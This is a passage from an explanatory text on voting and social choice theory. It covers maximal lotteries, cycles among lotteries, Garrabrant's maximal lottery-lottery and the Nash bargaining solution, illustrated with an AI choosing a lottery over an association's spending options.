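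This doesn't contradict Brandl and Brandt's claim that their rule respects unanimity. Each member prefers the split under their way of comparing lotteries, because it beats the result of the equal draw two times out of three.

The AI could list the equal draw as a fifth option. The draw would then be the Condorcet winner, since all three members prefer it to the split and, for each full project, two of them prefer the draw. But Members 1 and 2 might propose a coin toss between the roof and the panels, which gives each of them a 1/2 chance of their first choice instead of 1/3. Member 3 could reply with a 60 per cent chance of the panels and a 40 per cent chance of the reserve, which Members 2 and 3 both prefer to the coin toss. Any lottery the group considers loses to some other lottery, so there is a new cycle.

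Garrabrant proposed treating every lottery over the options as an option in its own right and finding a maximal lottery over those lotteries. Garrabrant calls the result a *maximal lottery-lottery*. The AI would first draw a lottery and then draw the final choice from it. Members compare lotteries by expected utility, so the AI has to know how strongly each member prefers one option to another. It doesn't have to compare the strength of different members' preferences, because each member compares lotteries using only their own utilities.

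In the association's example, the AI can find one. It draws the inner lottery so that each member's chance of getting their favourite is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2/3, and the three chances always add up to 1. A rival lottery that gives a member an expected utility of *x* then has at most a 3*x*/2 probability of winning that member's support. The members' expected utilities can't add up to more than 1, so on average the rival wins the support of at most half the members. Across both draws, each member gets their favourite a third of the time, and the AI never chooses the split.

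Garrabrant couldn't prove that every group has a maximal lottery-lottery. The usual existence proofs for games with infinitely many strategies require payoffs to change gradually. Here the payoffs can jump, because a tiny change in a lottery can reverse a member's preference, and with it the majority.

A later writer proved existence for a variant that removes the jumps. The variant compares two lotteries by the geometric means of the members' utilities, rather than by which one a random member prefers. This favors lotteries that give everyone something. Garrabrant replied that the variant amounts to the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses whatever gives the largest product of the members' utilities, and that it is no longer a form of majority rule.

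In the example, the Nash bargaining solution chooses the equal draw when the split is worth 0.1 and the split when it is worth 0.9. But if two members want only the roof and the third wants only the panels, the product is *p*²(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the roof. This is largest when *p* is 2/3, the same result as under random dictatorship, so the majority can no longer be sure of getting its way.

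The bargaining solution also avoids needing a common unit, because measuring one member's utility in a smaller unit multiplies every product by the same number. It does depend on where each member's zero is set. Zero is usually set at what each member would get if they all failed to agree, so somebody has to decide what happens to the money in that case before the AI can compute the solution.
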